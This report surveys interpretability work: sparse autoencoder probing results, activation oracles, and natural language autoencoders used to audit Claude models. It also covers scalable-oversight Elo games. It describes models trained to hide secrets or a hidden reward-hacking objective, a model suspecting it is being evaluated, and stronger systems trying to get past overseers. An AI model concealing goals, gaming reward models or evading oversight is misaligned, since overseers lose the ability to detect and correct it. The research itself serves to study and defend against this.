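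A parallel project at Google DeepMind gives better evidence on this point. In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained probes to detect users with harmful intentions, then tested them on datasets and jailbreaks (tricks for getting past a model's refusals) that were not in the training data. Ordinary linear probes were almost perfect even on these new prompts. Probes using a single SAE latent could not fit the training data. Probes using about 20 latents could, but they did distinctly worse than the linear probes on the new prompts. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half of this gap.

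The researchers also trained a linear probe on the SAE's full reconstruction of the activation. This probe could use everything the SAE had kept, with no limit on the number of latents, but it still did significantly worse on new prompts than a probe trained on the original activation. An ideal SAE would lose nothing in reconstruction, so at least part of the gap came from information these SAEs had lost, and Till's argument can't explain that part. The project isn't fully independent of Kantamneni's, since Nanda and Rajamanoharan worked on both, but the task and the tests were different.

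Sam Marks, an Anthropic researcher, drew another conclusion from the DeepMind results. Marks thinks sparse probing tests whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few sensible concepts, which isn't really a claim about SAEs. If a plain classifier works well for a task, interpretability as a whole is less necessary for that task. Marks would rather test SAEs on problems that nobody has the data to isolate. In earlier work, Marks and colleagues removed a classifier's reliance on gender by having people inspect its latents, without labelled examples of gender. Marks concedes that deleting gendered words later turned out to be a good baseline for that task too, so the task was easier than it had seemed.

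Peng, Movva and colleagues argue in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* that the field's negative results mostly concern acting on known concepts, while its positive results concern discovering unknown ones. Kantamneni's study fits this distinction, since nobody had been looking for the full stops or the bad CoLA labels. Logistic regression matched those discoveries only because the datasets had labels to train it on. It can't be trained on unlabelled text, where the fair comparison would be with other unsupervised methods. Marks is happy to regard SAEs as a kind of fancy clustering with some connection to the model's internal mechanisms, which is a much smaller ambition than recovering the model's own concepts.

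### DeepMind changes course

Smith and colleagues announced that their team would give fundamental SAE research lower priority. They wrote that their own probing results were "disheartening but not enough to pivot on their own", but other groups had found that SAEs fell short at steering models and at making them unlearn dangerous knowledge. The few clear wins were mostly on narrow tasks, such as stopping a model from writing regular expressions, a notation for text patterns. If SAEs were a big step forward, good uses should have been easier to find. The team kept SAEs as a debugging tool, having used them to spot formatting differences between its harmful and harmless prompts. Fixing these differences before the comparison slightly favoured the ordinary probes, which might otherwise have relied on them.

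By December 2025, the team had changed its approach to more than SAEs. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) describes its move from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems that directly matter for making advanced AI safe, with progress measured on concrete tasks. Nanda recommends starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting and probing, and designing new ones only after those have failed. Kantamneni and Engels had learned much the same lesson after starting with SAEs, a more complex method.

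### Better SAEs, or none

Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024, using the smaller model Gemma-2-2B. Later designs did slightly better at probing, but the trend was not statistically significant. Kantamneni and Engels saw the same pattern in *SAEBench* (Karvonen and colleagues, 2025), the standard set of SAE tests, where newer designs did not consistently improve on most practical tasks.

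The tests may not be sensitive enough to detect modest progress. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* reports that two of SAEBench's measures are too unreliable to use. A version of sparse probing was the most reliable measure examined, but even that measure was poor at distinguishing variants of the same design.

Some of the trouble may come from the encoder, which computes an SAE's latents in a single step with fixed weights rather than searching for the sparse combination that best fits each activation. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) found that both SAEs and linear probes fail on unfamiliar combinations of familiar concepts. Performance recovered as they replaced more of the one-step encoding with a search. This suggests that sparse descriptions could still be useful, and that linear probes, which performed best in Kantamneni's study,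 have weaknesses that the study's datasets didn't expose.

Results outside language are also more encouraging. In *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025), Olson, Hinck and colleagues used SAEs to steer the content of generated images and reported that SAEs showed strong potential for interpretability and generalisation.

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that a model's ordinary MLP neurons, which SAEs were meant to replace, are as sparse a set of features as an SAE's latents. They used these neurons to trace the causes of a model's behaviour. The 28 neurons that Feucht and colleagues found for addition are consistent with this result. Neurons are already part of the model, so using them requires no extra training and adds no reconstruction error. However, they may not be as easy to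 interpret as SAE latents, even if they are equally sparse, because a neuron that responds to several unrelated things is hard to label.

The labels are at least becoming easier to get. In November 2026, Neuronpedia, the site that had made SAEs so convenient for Kantamneni and Engels, announced on its blog, *The Residual Stream*, that it had added 8.6 million neurons from nine models.

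## Audits of trained models and games of oversight

An auditor examining a model that behaves oddly, or that may be hiding something, has to work out what to ask, whereas a probing benchmark provides the question and a set of labelled answers. SAEs should do better at auditing than they did at probing, because they list concepts that nobody chose in advance. At Anthropic, Kantamneni has worked on other auditing tools and on a test that compares one of them with SAEs.

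### Asking questions about an activation

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Kantamneni co-wrote the paper that introduced the term, and Anthropic summarised the paper on its alignment blog in late 2025. The researchers inserted an activation into the oracle's first layer, at the position of a placeholder token, and asked about it in plain English. They trained oracles to describe how a model would behave after an instruction such as "act like a pirate", to answer yes-or-no questions about a text, and to predict the words before or after the point where they recorded the activation.

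They then tried the oracles on models that other researchers had trained to keep secrets. One model gave hints about a secret word but never stated it, even when asked. The researchers took the activations at the start of its reply and asked the oracle, "What is the secret word?" The oracles matched or beat the best earlier method on three of four such tasks, although they had not been trained on activations from these models. On the fourth task, clever prompting could already extract the secret.

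An oracle answers only the question it receives, so the auditor needs some idea of what to look for. The oracle may also infer things that the model being audited has not. Anthropic gives the example of a model that has detected several facts about a user without inferring that the user is Irish. An oracle could make that inference itself and report it as the model's. SAEs are less able to do this because they are much simpler. They also break down the whole activation, at least in principle, without needing a question.

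### From numbers to text and back

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) also don't require a question. Kit Fraser-Taliente invented the original method in Anthropic's fellowship programme and is an equal first author of the 2026 paper with Kantamneni and Euan Ong. Chalnev independently developed a very similar design at about the same time.

The plan is the same as an SAE's, except that a passage of English replaces the active latents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues make two copies of the model they want to study. One copy, the describer, receives an activation h where it would normally receive a word, and writes four or five short snippets about it. The other copy, the rebuilder, sees only this text and produces its own version of the activation, ĥ. Training minimises

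loss = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

variance explained = 1 − loss / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activation. A rebuilder that ignored the text and always returned the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. If returning the average gave an error of 0.5 and the NLA's error was 0.15, the score would be 0.7.

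The rebuilder learns by ordinary regression. The describer needs reinforcement learning, because its output is a series of separate word choices and the error can't be traced back through them. Training makes descriptions that lead to better copies more likely.

This loss does not require the text to be true or even readable. The two copies could develop a private code, and in some early experiments the text became garbled while the reconstruction improved. The researchers therefore added a warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 read many pieces of text and wrote summaries of what a language model might be "thinking about" at the end of each, and the researchers first trained both copies on these summaries. After the warm start alone, the reconstruction explained 0.3 to 0.4 of the variance, and full training raised this to between 0.6 and 0.8. A penalty kept the describer from drifting too far from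 its initial style.

The researchers checked for a hidden code by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the text. But the describer begins by imitating Claude's guesses about what a model would be thinking, and the researchers acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases.

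### The replies in Russian

Anthropic used NLAs in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the model replied in Russian to a user who had mentioned vodka. The mention of vodka does not seem to have caused the switch, because the NLA's descriptions referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed the drink to champagne.

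Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined five transcripts, which ended in Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. In each, the descriptions mentioned the language of the eventual reply long before the model used it, and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages. The model seemed to keep returning to the idea that the user was not really an English speaker. This made the researchers suspect that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a response left in the original language. They looked for such examples and found them.

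The faulty data is good evidence because it doesn't depend on the NLA being right. It is less clear how much time the NLA saved, since an investigator without one might also have thought of searching for English prompts with non-English replies.

SAE features helped confirm another finding from the same audit. The researchers gave the model an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491, and a tool they had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before using the tool and then relied on its own answer. To check this, the researchers built an attribution graph, which estimates how much each SAE feature contributed to an output. A feature for numbers ending in 91, already active while the model read the problem, contributed more than a feature for numbers ending in 92, which came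 from the tool's result.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that NLA descriptions agreed strongly with SAE features but often made claims too specific for the features to confirm. They suggest using NLAs to generate hypotheses and slower methods to test them. An NLA describes a single activation and can't reveal the algorithm behind it, so tracing how an answer came about requires another method, such as an attribution graph.

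### A model with a hidden objective

To compare the tools, the researchers used an auditing game from earlier work at Anthropic. The target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a secret aim, which was to exploit the biases of reward models. These models often score language models during training, in place of human judges. The target's training text included invented documents about a fictitious Oxford study that listed 52 such biases, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes. Further training taught the target to exploit 47 of them and to hide that it was doing so.

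The auditor was an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. It could talk to the target and, depending on the run, use an NLA, an SAE or a search of the training data. To win, it had to go beyond noticing the chocolate and find the root cause, which was that the target was knowingly exploiting documented errors in reward models.

According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for a general audience, auditors with an NLA but no access to the training data won 12% to 15% of the time. Without an NLA, they won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. NLAs also helped auditors that could search all the training data. SAEs did not reliably help in any configuration. Their features revealed individual habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but not the idea that connected them.

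This result is harder for defenders of SAEs to explain away than the sparse probing result, because here the auditor did not know what to look for. The comparison was not quite even, though. Both tools were trained on general data without the invented documents, but the NLA started as a copy of the target, so its weights already contained some information about those documents, an advantage the SAE lacked. In an earlier version of the game, Bricken and colleagues found that auditors could win with an SAE trained on the target's own data.

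The choice of layer also mattered. The researchers read activations from just before the middle of the model, where earlier work had located a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs trained at a layer two-thirds of the way through the model mentioned particular biases but not reward models. An auditor of an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose, and even with the right one, the agents failed in more than five runs out of six. NLAs did not significantly increase the number of odd habits the agents found. When the agents could search only the text that contained the invented documents, searching alone worked well and the NLA added nothing.

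### What a good reconstruction proves

NLA descriptions often contain false details. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about general themes were more reliable than names or quotations, and that claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were more likely to be true. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, even as reconstruction improved.

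Claims about the model's reasoning are much harder to check than claims about the text, which an auditor can compare with the text itself. Since the describer is a full language model, it could infer things that the activation doesn't contain. NLAs also take a lot of compute. Training one for Gemma-3-27B took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors, and each activation needs a description of about 500 tokens, so reading every token becomes impractical beyond about 10,000 tokens.

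Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the problem lies in the training objective. A description might read "this state fires on words like 'sorry', and it is the model deciding to soften bad news". If the rebuilder needs only the first half to locate the activation, the second half could be false without affecting the score. SAEs have a similar weakness, but they don't present their output as a fluent explanation.

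Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have evidence from interventions. They asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number while a note in its instructions revealed that even numbers would earn a reward, and the model almost always gave an even one. They then edited the NLA's description to mention a penalty instead of a reward, ran both versions through the rebuilder, and added the difference to the model's activation. The model then gave odd numbers much more often. Šekrst and Geld accept that the state affects the choice, but they don't think this shows that the state is a belief about rewards, because it might just represent the instructions.

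NLA descriptions suggested that Claude suspected an evaluation on 26% of the problems in a popular coding benchmark, compared with less than 1% of ordinary conversations. The figure rose and fell as expected when the researchers steered the model towards or away from such suspicion, and it tended to fall when they made the prompts more realistic. Šekrst and Geld reply, correctly, that these experiments can't distinguish suspicion from a state representing how artificial a prompt looks, which would behave in the same way. But knowing that the model has noticed the artificiality may be enough to decide which test results to distrust.

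Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested the argument on an NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. The test used the rebuilder to select whichever of two descriptions gave a rebuilt activation closer to the original. It selected the right description over one from a different conversation in all 320 comparisons. But when the two descriptions differed by a single claim, such as "trademark" changed to "copyright", it selected the unaltered one only 60.2% of the time. With 35 conversations, the 95% interval runs from 47% to 73%, which includes the 50% expected by chance. Light paraphrases that kept every claim true increased the reconstruction error by 1.78 degrees on average, while changing one claim to a false one increased it by only 0.06 degrees.

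The experiment treats the NLA's description as true. Because these descriptions contain many errors, some edits may have replaced one false claim with another, which would pull the result towards chance. The experiment also covers only one small model, and only claims that anyone could check by reading the conversation. Still, it supports the argument that reconstruction puts little pressure on individual details.

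*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026), which shares an author, Mossing, with the original NLA paper, trained NLAs on Qwen3-8B and tested them on tasks that resemble audits. All the scores rose sharply in the first 100 training steps. By step 500, some were still rising, but the NLAs had become worse at revealing how the model solved maths problems and at identifying the period in which a book was written, even though reconstruction kept improving. Better reconstruction can therefore make an NLA less useful to an auditor.

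Some of their results favour NLAs. Qwen guessed a writer's age or native language more accurately from NLA descriptions of its own activations than from the text itself, for almost every wording of the question. The more capable Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone, so a strong auditor might not need the NLA for this. Bazzani and Mossing also reduced false claims by having another model reward accurate ones during only the last 50 steps of training. When they did this throughout training, the descriptions became vague.

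One of the less favourable results comes from *Would This Change Your Answer?*, a paper that Kantamneni co-wrote and that Bazzani and Mossing cite. It tested methods for predicting whether an edit to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. Several methods that read activations, including NLAs, did no better than reading the transcript. SAEs had similarly failed to beat a simple baseline in 2025.

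Anthropic is nevertheless giving this kind of work more priority. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team used to focus on fully understanding models by breaking them down into interpretable parts. Over the past year it has moved towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* described a similar change at Google DeepMind. One reason for Anthropic's change is that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Another is that Claude has misbehaved in real incidents, and investigators need to know what it was "thinking". The team now focuses on detecting misaligned reasoning that a model doesn't put into words and on finding the causes of unwanted behaviour, alongside more basic research.

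### Oversight as a game

In the auditing game, a newer and more capable model investigated an older one. Engels, Baek, Kantamneni and Tegmark had studied the opposite situation in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025). They treat oversight as a game between a weaker overseer and a stronger system that tries to get past it, and rate the players with Elo scores, as in chess. A player's chance of winning is

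P = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − own rating)/400))

For a player 400 points behind, the exponent is 1 and the chance is 1/11, or about 9%.

The researchers fitted a curve relating a model's skill at a particular game to its general capability, measured by its rating on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. The curve is flat for models too weak to play properly, rises in a straight line, and flattens again once extra capability no longer helps. They tried this method on a version of the mathematical game Nim, then applied it to four oversight games. With a gap of 400 points in general rating, the estimated success rates were 51.7% for a debate, 13.5% for the party game Mafia, 10.0% for checking code for hidden flaws, and 9.4% for a war game. The rates differ because the same gap in general rating can produce a larger or smaller gap in skill at each game, and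 because one role can be easier than the other.

The researchers also modelled oversight in several steps. A trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted model for the next step. Smaller gaps make each step easier, but every step has to succeed. These invented cases show the tradeoff for a total gap of 400 points:

| Steps | Gap per step | Success if the roles are equally hard | Success if the overseer's role is worth 400 extra points |
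|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 9.1% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 200 | 5.8% | 57.7% |
| 4 | 100 | 1.7% | 52.0% |

Extra steps help only when the overseer has an advantage, and even then only up to a point.

The percentages depend on strong assumptions. Multiplying the chances treats the steps as independent, but models with the same blind spots would tend to fail together. A rating based on people's preferences in chat is a rough measure of capability, and the straight part of the curve may not continue for models stronger than those tested. The model also assumes that a stronger system that passes can be trusted with the next step, although a system could behave well in one game and not in another. The overseer couldn't inspect the other player's activations in any of the four games, so the estimates don't apply to audits that use tools such as NLAs.
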